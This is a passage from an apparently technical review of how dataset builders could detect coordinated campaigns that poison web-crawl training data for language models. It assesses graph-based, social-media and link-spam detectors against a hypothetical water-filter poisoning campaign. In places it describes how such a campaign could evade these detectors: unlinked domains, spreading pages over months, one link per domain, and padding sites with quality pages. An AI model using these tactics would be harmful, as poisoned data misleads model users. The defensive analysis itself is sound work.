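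A graph in which half of all pairs are linked is a poor model of the web, and the conclusions change a lot when links are rare. *Computational Lower Bounds for Community Detection on Random Graphs* (Hajek, Wu and Xu, 2014) studies groups whose members link to each other only a constant factor more often than everyone else does. The paper finds three regimes: detection is easy, possible but too slow (if the clique conjecture holds), or impossible. The smallest group that is easy to detect again has √*n* members or more. Small groups are hard to detect because they contain so few links. If one pair in a million is linked by chance and campaign pairs are ten times as likely to be linked, a campaign of 250 pages contains an average of 0.3 internal links.

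A group is much easier to detect if nearly all its members link to each other. *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs* (Elimelech and Huleihel, 2025) derives general limits that cover this case. If two domains link by chance with a probability of one in a million, a fully linked group of four domains meets the paper's condition for detection. A direct calculation gives a consistent result, since chance would produce about 6,000 fully linked groups of three in the August crawl, but almost certainly none of four. The search is also fast, because each domain has only about 33 links to check.

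A dataset builder decides what counts as a link between pages and can choose something rare, so the gap between possible and practical detection isn't an inherent obstacle. Success then depends on whether a campaign leaves enough of these links. A partial set may reveal that a group exists without revealing which pages belong to it, and the builder needs to know the pages to delete the campaign. *Detection-Recovery and Detection-Refutation Gaps via Reductions from Planted Clique* (2023) explains that detecting a group and identifying its members can differ in difficulty.

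The result about groups of four also assumes that links are independent, and links based on shared features never are. If 33 domains share an odd line of HTML, each is linked to all the others, so they form a clique of 33. With a million equally common values of one feature, the overall link rate is still one in a million, but the crawl would contain about 50 billion fully linked groups of four instead of none. For such groups to be useful evidence, the builder has to require links that rest on several features, and the calculation again depends on whether those features are independent.

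### Groups that hide behind normal links

An attacker can also disguise a group by adding ordinary-looking links. On review sites, for example, fake accounts review popular restaurants as well as the ones that pay them. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that resists this camouflage and proves a limit on how much fraud the algorithm can miss.

FRAUDAR works on a graph with accounts on one side and products on the other. For crawl data, these could be domains and features, such as a rare phrase or a link target. This avoids the problem of automatic cliques, because a domain has just one link to each feature it contains. The suspiciousness of a set *S* of accounts and products is

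*g*(*S*) = [sum of 1/log(*d* + 5) over all links inside *S*] / (number of nodes in *S*),

where *d* is the total number of links that the product has. Dividing by the logarithm gives less weight to popular products. The algorithm starts with the whole graph, repeatedly removes the least suspicious node, and returns the highest-scoring set it passed through. Hooi and colleagues proved that this set scores at least half as much as the best possible one.

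Camouflage fails because links to honest products fall outside the fraudulent group and don't change the weights of the links inside it. Those weights depend only on the products. If they depended on how many links an account has, a fake account could dilute its suspicious links by adding harmless ones. A builder who adapts the method should therefore give less weight to features that many domains share, but should never give a domain's links less weight because the domain has many of them.

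The limit on missed fraud is as follows. A group of *m* accounts and *p* products can escape only if it has at most

2(*m* + *p*) × *g** × log(*m*/λ + 5)

internal links. Here *g** is the score of the set that the algorithm found, and λ is the smallest share of any customer's links that comes from the fake accounts (a customer is a product whose owner pays for them). On a TripAdvisor graph, 50 fake accounts serving between 100 and 1,000 products would have to fill less than 2% of the possible links to be sure of escaping this guarantee.

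The guarantee may be of little use on the web. It depends on *g**, and Hooi and colleagues note that the method is unlikely to catch a group much sparser than the densest normal ones. Suppose a web agency has 100 client sites that share 20 features found nowhere else. Using natural logarithms, the agency's group scores about 3.6, while the 250 campaign documents score 0.18 if they share one unique phrase. The guarantee then covers only groups with more than about 10,000 links, and the campaign has 250. To outscore the agency, the actor would have to leave about 22 shared features on every page. A builder could remove known agencies first, but there are many such harmless networks and no complete list of them.

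The assumption about λ is also weak. A restaurant that buys reviews needs enough of them to move its rating, so the fake reviews make up a noticeable share of its total, and each one adds a link to the graph. A poisoned document adds no such link if it shares no phrase or web address with the rest of the campaign, yet it can still affect a model.

The experiments with FRAUDAR also had a much easier base rate. Hooi and colleagues planted 200 fake accounts and 200 fake products in an Amazon review graph with 2,000 of each. The planted accounts were therefore around a tenth of the total, compared with one domain in 132,000 for the water-filter campaign. The algorithm found the fake accounts with an F-measure (a combined score for precision and recall) above 0.95 when at least 4% of the possible links within the group were present, even when the fraudsters used hijacked accounts.

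### Who pays for false positives

A dataset builder who drops 2.14 million harmless pages loses 0.1% of the crawl, and the pages stay online. A social media company that suspended 2.14 million innocent users to catch 200 fake ones would face a scandal. If the builder deletes pages automatically, nobody has to look at the alarms, which avoids the problem that worried Axelsson: a security officer who sees too many false alarms will start to ignore all of them.

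Dataset builders already discard far more than this. *Olmo 3* kept less than 4% of its original documents, and *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) calculates that the DCLM-Baseline dataset retains 2.1% of its original text pool. Some filtering rules are crude. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, removed every source with more than four subdomains because such sites typically contain spam. By these standards, the page filter with one true find in 10,700 would discard little text for what it catches. It would leave 50 campaign documents, fewer than the 100 that failed to plant a gibberish backdoor. However, no one has built a page filter that finds 80% of a carefully written campaign.

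This argument wrongly assumes that all pages are equally replaceable. Suppose a small language has 20,000 pages in the crawl, most of them published by one religious organisation on 30 sites with the same template. A coordination detector could easily flag the whole network. Removing it would cut only 0.001% of the crawl, but nearly all the text the model could have learned from in that language. Small businesses face a similar risk because they tend to use cheap hosting and ready-made templates, while a large newspaper has its own software and a name that dataset builders would recognise.

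There is good evidence that existing filters have uneven effects. *Data Caricatures* (2025) found that African American Language is often underrepresented in open training corpora, and cited earlier work showing that the C4 dataset's blocklist disproportionately removes it. No comparable measurement exists for coordination detectors, so harm to small languages and small sites is plausible but not established.

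False positives can also weaken the defence on obscure subjects. If a detector deleted 80% of the campaign's 250 pages about the water filter and 80% of the 750 honest ones, 50 false pages and 150 honest ones would remain. The campaign would still account for a quarter of the training pages about the product, although the smaller number of false pages should reduce its effect.

A builder can limit these losses by measuring them separately for each language and type of site, and by adding a second check where they are high. *FineWeb2* did something similar for language errors. About a third of its 1,900 languages had contamination scores above 10%, so the builders kept only documents containing words distinctive of the language. When the word lists proved too strict for some languages, they restored pages whose web addresses included the language's name or code. In a manual audit of three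 smaller languages, precision had improved by almost 30% for some of them.

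## Tests of coordination detection on social media accounts

Finding out whether real campaigns leave enough rare links to form a dense group requires data from real campaigns. Researchers have been able to check this on social media because in 2018 Twitter began publishing data on accounts it had linked to state-backed influence campaigns.

### Disputes over the definition

Facebook introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour in July 2018, after a Russian organisation called the Internet Research Agency used the platform to influence the 2016 US presidential election. In 2019 the company defined it as using several accounts, pages or groups together to mislead people or Facebook, with fake accounts central to the operation.

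Other platforms and most researchers don't use the term in quite the same way. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues reviewed 125 papers in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024, published in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2026) and found no agreed definition. In one of their examples, from June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend. Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against them because they used no fake accounts. Platforms also disagreed about Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda effort against Hong Kong's democracy movement. Google and Twitter labelled it an influence or information operation, while Reddit considered it low-quality content that broke no rules.

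Researchers tend to define coordination by whatever their own method measures, such as similar behaviour, posting at the same time or shared intent. Mannocci and colleagues also point out that the field has no standard null model, which is a way to calculate how often independent users would act alike by chance. Without one, researchers can rank pairs of accounts by similarity but can't say how surprising the top pairs are.

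### Building a similarity network

Most detectors begin with a table of which accounts shared which items. An item can be a link, a retweeted post or a sequence of hashtags. In the version that Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) describe in *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, rare items then get more weight, because sharing a story that everyone is sharing says little about a pair of accounts. A common choice of weight is ln(*N*/*d*), where *N* is the number of accounts in the collection and *d* is the number that shared the item. Each account becomes a vector, a list with the weight of every item it shared and a zero for every item it did not. The similarity of two accounts is

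cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 if they shared exactly the same things and 0 if they have nothing in common.

In an example collection of 1,000 accounts, account A shares three popular stories, each shared by 500 accounts, and two obscure links, each shared by 10. B shares the same two obscure links and a third one. C shares only the two obscure links. D shares A's three popular stories and an obscure link that none of the other three shares. A popular story has a weight of ln 2, or about 0.7, and an obscure link has a weight of ln 100, or about 4.6.

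| Pair | Items in common | Similarity without weights | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 obscure | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A and C | 2 obscure | 0.63 | 0.98 |
| B and C | 2 obscure | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| A and D | 3 popular | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| B and D, C and D | None | 0 | 0 |

Without the weights, A looks more like D than like B or C, but applying them reduces the link between A and D almost to zero. The next step is to drop weak edges. In this example, any threshold between 0.05 and 0.80 leaves A, B and C connected to one another and D isolated.

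Large networks rarely separate into groups this cleanly, so researchers look for densely linked areas. Community detection algorithms such as Louvain divide the network into groups with more internal links than a random network would have. Luceri and colleagues prefer to score each account by eigenvector centrality, which is high when an account has strong links to other high-scoring accounts, and to discard the low scorers. In the example network with all its edges, D would score about 3% as high as A.

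Researchers usually choose the thresholds arbitrarily, as Mannocci and colleagues complain, and a value that suits one dataset may not suit another. In *Coordinated Information Campaigns on Social Media* (2023), Ng and Iamnitchi tried to avoid fixed thresholds by keeping a link only if it was stronger than a statistical model predicted for that pair of accounts, at a significance level of about 1%. They then searched each community for pairs with unusual timing, wording or network position, and left human analysts to decide what those pairs were doing.

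### Adding time

Two accounts that post the same link ten seconds apart are more suspicious than two that post it a week apart. The simplest timing rule counts a shared item only if both accounts post it within a fixed window. The windows in the literature range from one second to 11 days.

Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, replace the window with a gradual discount. For one type of action, such as sharing links, the weight between accounts *u* and *v* is

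*w*(*u*, *v*) = Σₖ Σ e^(−βΔ*t*) / (*n*ₖ − 1).

The first sum runs over the items *k* that both accounts shared. The second runs over the time gaps Δ*t* between one account's post of an item and the other account's next post of it. The number of accounts that shared the item is *n*ₖ, and β sets how quickly the evidence weakens as the gap grows. When two accounts post a link one right after the other, that adds almost 0.1 to the pair's weight if 11 accounts shared the link, but only 0.001 if 1,001 did.

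Staff at the platforms have built similar detectors using the platforms' own data, which is much richer. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for spammers who sell Likes on Facebook. It uses only records of which users liked which Pages and exactly when, and it searches for groups of users who liked the same Pages at around the same times. SynchroTrap, which Cao, Yang and colleagues present in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, clusters accounts whose actions are loosely synchronised. Its targets include fake accounts and real ones that attackers have taken over, so it doesn't depend on the account itself looking fake.

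### Results on accounts that Twitter removed

Luceri and colleagues tested the standard method on 9,663 accounts in Twitter's archive that had taken part in campaigns from China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia and Venezuela. They compared these with about 159,000 ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same periods. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen campaign account scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

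With the thresholds from earlier studies, dropping weak edges gave an average AUC between 0.47 and 0.61, depending on the type of item, which is hardly better than guessing. The researchers tuned the thresholds using the labels, which raised the range to between 0.52 and 0.72. Merging five networks into one and ranking accounts by centrality raised the AUC to 0.83. Merging helped because campaigns use different tactics. The network of shared links, for instance, contained 94% of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled accounts from all the campaigns, and it found 70% of the campaign accounts with a precision of 95%.

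Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, tested whether a classifier could recognize campaigns from the recent activity of predefined groups of accounts. Ten of the groups were campaigns from Twitter's archive. The other four were members of the US Congress, members of the UK Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and a random set of users. When the classifier was trained on earlier activity from the same campaigns, it reached an F-measure of 0.98. On campaigns and communities that were not in its training data, its best F-measure was 0.71. With nine legitimate groups for every campaign, precision fell as low as 0.28, so nearly three quarters of the alarms were false.

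Many of the false alarms had no obvious cause, but some did. For example, members of Congress tweeted so similarly around the State of the Union address in February 2019 that the classifier labeled them a disinformation campaign. Vargas and colleagues also found that each campaign coordinated differently, which helps explain why a classifier trained on some campaigns did poorly on others. Someone searching a crawl for a new poisoning campaign would face this harder task of detecting a campaign absent from the training data, and would also have to find the group first.

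In the largest comparison, Iannucci and colleagues ranked 20 methods on each of 26 labelled datasets, using a measure that rewards large clusters made up mostly of campaign accounts. Their own method, which keeps a separate network for each type of action, came first with an average rank of 3.1. Rules that count retweets within 10, 30 or 60 seconds had average ranks between 11 and 14, and simply counting shared retweets came last at 15.4. Fixed time windows can still work well, since one method that used them to compare whom accounts mention had an average rank of 3.4.

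The evidence is mixed on how well shared links reveal coordination, which matters for web pages because a crawl has plenty of links and no retweets. Shared links were the best of the five signals when Luceri's team tuned the thresholds, but the weakest of the four in the method by Iannucci's team. The teams also disagree about synchronised posting times, which Luceri's team tried and left out because they helped so little.

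### Why these scores are probably too high

Twitter's archive contains only the campaigns that Twitter caught, and Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the company knows how it identified them. If Twitter's staff looked for accounts that shared the same links and near-identical posts, a detector that uses the same signals will do well on the archive but might do much worse on campaigns the staff missed.

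The dataset also has about 60 times as many tweets per campaign account as per ordinary account. Twitter released every tweet from the campaign accounts, an average of about 5,100 each, while the researchers collected only about 80 per ordinary account. The campaign accounts therefore had far more chances to match another account. This matters particularly for the merged network, which links two accounts if they are connected in any of the five networks, however weakly. Some of the 0.83 may reflect the number of tweets collected per account.

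*Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) matches the two groups more closely. One of its tests combines tweets about Black Lives Matter that Russian campaign accounts posted in June 2016 with all other tweets on the subject from that month that were still online in July 2023. Both groups therefore cover the same topic in the same month. But Twitter and its users had presumably deleted a lot of spam and other suspicious material in those seven years, so the remaining ordinary tweets would contain unusually little of it.

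The biggest difference between detecting campaigns among social media accounts and among web domains is the base rate. Campaign accounts made up 5.7% of the accounts in Luceri's data. At that base rate, a recall of 70% and a precision of 95% imply a false positive rate of roughly 0.22%. If a detector for domains had the same recall and false positive rate on the August 2026 crawl, it would flag 175 of the 250 domains in the water-filter campaign and about 74,000 harmless ones, so about one flagged domain in 425 would belong to the campaign.

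### A search without labels

In *Uncovering coordinated cross-platform information operations*, Minici, Cinus and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the 2024 US election without knowing in advance which accounts were coordinated. They collected 17.8 million tweets about the election from 2.7 million users between May and July. Using the links that accounts shared in May, they built a similarity network of about 2,000 accounts and 7,000 edges. They then kept only the 34 accounts above the 99th percentile of centrality.

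There is strong evidence that these accounts were coordinated. Fifteen had the same sentence in their profiles, including the same misspelling of "click". The 34 accounts promoted six mock news sites, four of which had identical content. Yet X (formerly Twitter) had suspended only eight of the accounts by late October. A platform's list can therefore also make a detector look worse than it is. Using suspensions as ground truth here would have given a precision of 24%, even though nearly all of the accounts appear to have been correctly detected.

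The study can't provide an estimate of recall. Minici and colleagues chose a strict threshold to avoid accusing innocent users, and they expect that they missed other coordinated activity. A dataset builder can tolerate more false positives, as discussed earlier, and could set a looser threshold.

The study also shows that social media accounts can reveal hidden networks of websites. A dataset builder who had the list of 34 accounts could have used it to block the six sites. But those sites needed human visitors, so somebody had to post links to them. A poisoning campaign needs only enough links for a crawler to find its pages, so there may be no accounts to detect.

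### From accounts to domains

Mannocci and colleagues describe each action on social media by its type, target, content and time. To run the same method on a web crawl, a dataset builder needs a substitute for each of these and for the account that performs the action.

| On social media | Nearest equivalent in a crawl | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Domain, or a single page or comment on a site where many people write | A stable identity for the author |
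| Shared link, hashtag or retweeted post | Outgoing link, rare phrase or reused passage | Buttons and tags that make people's actions easy to compare |
| Time of the post | Date of the first crawl that contains the page | Precision, from a second to about a month |
| Earlier posts by the account | Other pages on the domain | Most of the evidence of repeated behaviour |
| Accounts that a platform removed | Website networks that investigators have exposed | Large labelled datasets |

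The loss of history is probably the most serious problem. These methods rely on accounts that repeatedly act alike, and researchers deliberately filter out the rest. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, ignore any account that has shared fewer than 10 different links. Ng and Iamnitchi drop every pair of accounts that coincided only once. In the water-filter campaign, each domain carries one campaign document, so any two domains may share only one thing. Both filters would tend to remove these domains before the search began.

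A builder could switch the filters off, but the harmless pages on each domain would then hide the connection between domains. Suppose two domains each have the average 65 pages in the crawl, with 10 distinctive links or phrases per page. If they share one of their 650 items, and all items have equal weight, their similarity is 1/650, or about 0.0015. In practice it would be even lower, because the weighting favours rare items, and the phrase that appears on all 250 campaign domains is less rare than the hundreds that appear on only one.

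Comparing pages instead of domains avoids this dilution. Under the same assumptions, two campaign pages would have a similarity of 1/10. Some social media researchers already build networks of posts, which Mannocci and colleagues consider interchangeable with networks of accounts because every post has a known author. A web page often has no known author, so a group of similar pages can't be traced to an account whose other activity could confirm the suspicion. A network of pages would also have 2.14 billion nodes instead of 33.1 million. But comparing pages is the only real option for the 100 documents on other people's sites, because the domain as a whole has nothing to do with the campaign.

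Timing is even less useful, because a crawl date shows only that a page was online by then. Two documents that went online in the same minute can first appear in different crawls, and two that the actor published months apart can first appear in the same one. A builder could still treat "first seen in August 2026" as a shared item, but about 700 million addresses share it, so in the formula by Iannucci's team it would add roughly one part in 700 million to the weight of any pair.

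Even exact timestamps for every page would give lockstep detectors like *CopyCatch* very little to work with, because people who poison training sets and people who manipulate social media have different reasons to coordinate. Ng and Iamnitchi start from the idea that a message has to appear many times within a short interval to reach a large audience on social media. A burst of posts can also push a topic into a platform's list of trends. Somebody who is trying to poison a training set gains nothing from a burst. A page counts the same whether it went online in March or in August, as long as it is there when the crawler arrives, so the actor in the example can spread the work over six months without weakening its effect.

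### Fans, activists and news networks

Critics of this research object that many people coordinate for good reasons. Fans promote a singer, activists agree on a hashtag, and emergency services repeat each other's warnings. Cinus and colleagues searched Facebook for accounts that posted very similar text about the 2024 election and found 16, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network. The method correctly identified the accounts as connected, but they were not hiding the connection.

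Vargas and colleagues included legislators and academics in their tests so that false alarms would show up. Other researchers use strict thresholds, which flag fewer innocent people but don't distinguish disciplined groups of activists from disciplined groups of trolls. The review by Mannocci and colleagues recommends first using a detector to find groups that act alike, then having analysts examine whether the members are who they claim to be, whether they do harm, how organised they are and how their behaviour changes over time.

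Telling authentic coordination from inauthentic coordination is still difficult on social media. The usual test scores how automated an account looks, but some honest accounts are automated and many troll accounts are run by people. Mannocci and colleagues describe coordination that is authentic, spontaneous and harmless as completely unstudied, so nobody knows how often detectors would flag it.

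On the web, most of the clues for this second task are missing. A domain has no automation score, and services that rate the reliability of news sites are unlikely to have rated 250 obscure blogs. News syndication should be easier, because member sites usually print the same article word for word and deduplication removes most of the copies. Advocacy is harder. If a health charity asked its supporters to warn people about lead in old pipes, and 250 of them wrote about it in their own words on their own sites, they could look just like the water-filter campaign in a similarity network. The builder would have to check whether the posts are true to tell the two apart.

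## Tests of link-spam detection on labelled web collections

Search engines ran into hidden website networks years before social media companies published data on fake accounts. They rank a page partly by the links that point to it, so anyone who owns enough sites can raise a page's ranking by linking to it from all of them. A link farm is a group of sites that exists for this purpose. Like the water-filter campaign, it has one hidden owner who runs many sites that look unrelated. Researchers who study link farms also have collections of sites that people have labelled by hand as spam or not, which are scarce elsewhere on the web.

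### Rank, trust and distrust in a small graph

PageRank, the best-known link-based ranking method, gives page *p* the score

*r*(*p*) = α Σ *r*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α)/*N*,

where the sum runs over the pages *q* that link to *p*, ω(*q*) is the number of pages that *q* links to, and *N* is the total number of pages. The usual value of α is 0.85. Each page starts with the same small amount, (1 − α)/*N*, and passes on 85% of its score, split equally among the pages it links to.

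In *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) changed only the starting amounts in PageRank. A person checks a small set of seed sites. The good ones share the whole starting amount, and every other site starts with zero. Trust then spreads along links, on the assumption that good sites seldom link to bad ones. A related measure, spam mass, is the share of a page's PageRank that comes from untrusted pages.

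Suppose the web has eight sites. A university, the only seed, links to a gardening blog and a local newspaper. Three link-farm sites link to a shop. The blog's only link also goes to the shop, from a comment the shop's owner posted. The last site, a plumber's honest notes, has no links in or out. The scores below are in units of 0.15/8, the amount each site starts with in PageRank.

| Site | Inbound links | PageRank | TrustRank | Spam mass |
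|---|---|---|---|---|
| University (seed) | None | 1.00 | 8.00 | 0% |
| Newspaper | University | 1.43 | 3.40 | 70% |
| Blog | University | 1.43 | 3.40 | 70% |
| Shop | Three farm sites and the blog | 4.76 | 2.89 | 92% |
| Each farm site | None | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |
| Plumber | None | 1.00 | 0 | 100% |

The shop has the highest PageRank because it gets 0.85 from each farm site and 1.21 from the blog, in addition to 1 of its own. The farm sites have no trust to pass on, so the shop's TrustRank would be zero without the comment. The comment gives the shop almost as much trust as the newspaper has. If the blog also linked to 100 other sites, the comment would be worth only 0.03.

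The shop has a high spam mass, but so does the honest newspaper, at 70%, because a single seed accounts for little of any site's score. The plumber's site has a spam mass of 100%, the same as the farm sites. The measure therefore needs many seeds, and it is useful only for pages with a high PageRank, where it shows whether the rank came from trusted sites.

BadRank spreads distrust by starting from known spam and following links backwards, so a site becomes suspect if it links to spam. If somebody reports the shop, running the TrustRank formula on the reversed links gives each farm site a distrust score of 1.7. The blog also gets 1.7 because of a comment its owner didn't write, and the university gets 1.4 for linking to the blog.

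### Results on hand-labelled sites

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on AltaVista's August 2003 web crawl, which they grouped into 31 million sites. To find seed sites, they first ranked sites by how much of the web could be reached from them. The top of this list was full of spam because spammers had copied a large web directory with all its links. The researchers removed sites that no major directory listed, checked 1,250 of the rest by hand and kept 178, each run by an identifiable organisation.

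"Combating Web Spam with TrustRank" ranked sites by PageRank, divided them into 20 groups that each held 5% of the total PageRank, and sampled 50 sites from each group. Of the 748 usable sites in the sample, 135 were spam. Spam made up almost 20% of the second group and half of the ninth and tenth. When the sites were ranked by TrustRank instead, the top five groups contained almost no spam.

The method did much worse further down the ranking. A cut-off below the tenth TrustRank group would keep 55% of the good sites in the sample, and 86% of the sites it kept would be good. From these figures, it would remove about 59% of the spam and 45% of the good sites, which is a poor result for a dataset builder. Of the 31 million sites, 13.2 million had no inbound links and so had a TrustRank of zero. Gyöngyi and colleagues did not consider this critical, since a search engine ranks such sites low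 anyway. But a training set can include low-ranked pages as easily as high-ranked ones.

Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) found in *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* that pages with extreme statistics were very likely to be spam. *Content evaluation* (Manasse, Fetterly and Najork, 2006), a patent application, describes several of these statistics. One is the number of host names a page links to, divided by the number of server addresses behind them. A page that seems to link to 500 different sites, all at one server address, has a ratio of 500. Others identify very long host names and servers whose pages all have nearly the same number of words.

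These tests find pages that a program has generated in bulk. *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a blog summary of the work, reports that the researchers inspected 751 pages from a crawl of 150 million addresses and found 61 spam pages, or 8.1%. The water-filter campaign is far rarer and has no bulk-generated pages, so none of these statistics would look extreme for its pages.

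The most detailed public test used WEBSPAM-UK2006, a crawl of 77.9 million pages from about 11,400 hosts in the .uk domain. Volunteers labelled several thousand hosts, 22% of them as spam. Castillo, Donato and colleagues trained decision trees on 140 link measurements and 96 text measurements per host in *Know your Neighbors* (2006 draft, published 2007). The text measurements included word counts and how much the text could be compressed.

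| Evidence | Spam hosts found | Normal hosts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% |
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% |
| Both | 78.7% | 5.7% |
| Both, plus two rounds of predictions for linked hosts | 88.4% | 6.3% |

For the last row, they added the average spam prediction for a host's neighbours in the link graph as a new measurement, retrained the classifier, and then repeated both steps. This helped because spam hosts tend to be neighbours. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts that linked to them were also spam.

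Castillo and colleagues also tested the ratio of TrustRank to PageRank, which is closely related to spam mass. The ratio separated spam from normal hosts well for a single measurement, but on its own it wrongly flagged around 25% of normal hosts, even with 3,800 seeds.

A classifier may not do as well on other collections. Earlier researchers reported an F-measure of 0.877 on another collection, while Castillo's team got 0.683 on this one with essentially the same text measurements and technique. This collection also counts 3,106 hosts in government, university and similar domains as normal, although nobody checked them. Such hosts are probably easy to recognise, so the false positive rate for small private sites may be higher than 6.3%. The labels are also noisy. Among 17 shopping hosts under the domain cheapcat.co.uk, volunteers labelled the sportswear and jewellery hosts as spam but the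 bathroom host as normal.

Even if the best result carried over to the August 2026 crawl, the classifier would flag 221 of the 250 campaign domains along with 2.1 million harmless ones. About one flagged domain in 9,400 would belong to the campaign.

The recall is unlikely to carry over to a poisoning campaign, though, because the classifier relies on links that a link farm needs and a poisoning campaign does not. A document in a training set can influence a model whether or not other campaign pages link to it, so the actor can leave the 150 domains unconnected. The 100 documents on other people's sites are surrounded by those sites' ordinary links. Links would still help detect a careless actor, such as one who ends every document with a link to the same online shop.

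### Link graphs and unreliable news sites

Researchers have more recently used link graphs to judge whether a site is credible, which is closer to what a dataset builder wants to know. *Detection and Discovery of Misinformation Sources using Attributed Webgraphs* (2024) summarises several studies that found that news sites with similar political leanings form clusters in the link graph. These sites link to one another to share readers and stories, so the finding is weak evidence of how sites link when their owner wants them to look unrelated.

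In *CrediBench*, Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025) built monthly link graphs from Common Crawl, each with 45 to 51 million domains and at least a billion links, and trained models to classify domains as credible or not. On the December 2024 graph, giving every domain the same label was right 53.0% of the time. The best model using only links reached 68.9% accuracy, the best using only text reached 72.8%, and combining links and text reached about 84%. Adding the graphs and text from the previous two months raised accuracy to 85%.

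Links and text clearly contain different information, but the test mostly measures phishing detection. Around 650,000 of the 662,575 labelled domains come from collections made for detecting fake login pages and similar fraud. A model trained only on the misinformation labels scored 47.1% on the full test set, which is worse than always giving the same answer. On a separate set of 11,520 news sites, which experts had rated for quality from 0 to 1, always guessing the average rating produced a mean error of 0.167. Using links alone reduced this to 0.128, and text alone to 0.118. Using both together over three months reduced it to 0.107, only slightly better than text alone.

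The link-only models also did poorly on the following month's data. One trained on October's graph was 73.0% accurate in October and 47.5% in November, while a model that used both text and links stayed at about 81%. Kondrup and colleagues suggest that the web's links change too quickly, since only 19% of the links in their three monthly graphs appeared in all three.

That may not be the whole explanation. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) compared the ranks of hosts in Common Crawl's link graphs over gaps of up to 15 months. The correlations were between 0.85 and 0.92, so a host's position in the graph is quite stable even though individual links appear and disappear. The failed models started with random numbers for each domain instead of a description, which may have made them fragile.

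For a low-volume campaign, a routine cleaning step matters more than any of these scores. Kondrup and colleagues by default remove domains with fewer than three links to save computing time. This step would remove a new campaign domain with one inbound link and no outgoing links before the analysis began, although the domain's pages would still be in the crawl.

### How a crawler finds a new domain

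The actor can avoid linking the campaign's domains to each other, but the crawler still has to discover each domain. It has already found the 100 sites that belong to other people, and it probably found the 50 expired domains before they lapsed. The campaign's weak point is the 100 new registrations, which the crawler has yet to discover.

A sitemap is a file listing a site's own pages, so it helps a crawler that has already found the site but doesn't usually solve this problem. The sitemap standard lets one domain host another's sitemap if the other domain's robots.txt file points to it. An actor who did this for all 100 domains would leave a direct record of the connection.

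A crawler usually finds a new domain through a link from a page it already visits. The simplest way for an actor to get 100 domains crawled is to link to all of them from one such page. That page is easy to find in the link lists of the WAT files, because it links to 100 domains absent from every earlier crawl, most of them with no other inbound link. Web design agencies and directories of new businesses publish similar pages, so the dataset builder would have to compare the linked sites before concluding anything. If the actor instead links each domain to the next, the crawler needs only one outside link to reach them all, but the 100 domains then form a chain of new sites with hardly any links from outside.

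A more careful actor would get a separate link for each domain from an unrelated site, perhaps in a comment. This takes more work but leaves no obvious hub or chain. To save effort, though, the actor might put one of these links in the comment that recommends the water filter under the article about kitchen repairs. The builder could then follow the link from that document, on somebody else's site, to one on a site the actor owns. Without the link, only the text would connect the two documents.

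One good link may also be enough to get a domain crawled. Harmonic centrality, which Common Crawl uses to set its priorities, gives site *x* the score

*H*(*x*) = Σ 1/*d*(*y*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all other sites *y*, and *d*(*y*, *x*) is the smallest number of links that leads from *y* to *x*. If most of the web can reach a popular blog in three links, it can reach a new domain linked from that blog in four. The new domain then gets about three quarters of the blog's centrality (1/4 divided by 1/3), however many other links the blog has. PageRank would divide the blog's score among all of them. An actor therefore needs only one link from a well-connected site, although a comment may not provide it, because many comment systems mark their links "nofollow", which asks crawlers to ignore them.

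Rank-based selection does not seem to be a strong barrier after discovery either. In the early-2024 crawl that Ostendorff studied, Common Crawl had already fetched nearly all the addresses it knew for most hosts. A small domain with 30 pages about gardening and one about a water filter could easily be one of those hosts.

A different crawling policy might even help the actor. Ostendorff proposes fetching three pages from each host, scoring them with a quality classifier and then crawling the best-scoring hosts in depth. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. But the actor could raise a host's score by surrounding the false document with well-written pages about local history.

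All of this applies to crawlers that find sites by following links. A commercial supplier may also take new domain names from registration records, and its crawler would then find the domains even if no other site linked to them.

### Weighting domains by trust

A dataset builder could use trust directly, sampling pages from low-trust domains less often or excluding them, without trying to identify the campaign. The main advantage is that this works even if the campaign's domains have nothing in common. An attacker who registers 10,000 domains gains very little if none of them has a link from a trusted site, and such links are harder to get than domain names.

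*AuthRank* (2025) applies a similar idea to systems that look up documents about computer security threats before answering a question. It builds a network of citations between documents and computes a PageRank-style authority score to defend against planted documents. The system gave more accurate answers on a standard dataset, but the collection it scores is far smaller and more orderly than a web crawl.

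The paper also describes two problems with an earlier method, ClaimTrust, that would matter for a crawl. False claims could gain high authority when they appeared among many true ones, and the actor in the example uses the harmless pages for this purpose. ClaimTrust also allowed negative links, which an attacker could use to lower the scores of legitimate documents. BadRank has a similar weakness, since anyone who can post a link to known spam on an honest site can make that site look suspect.

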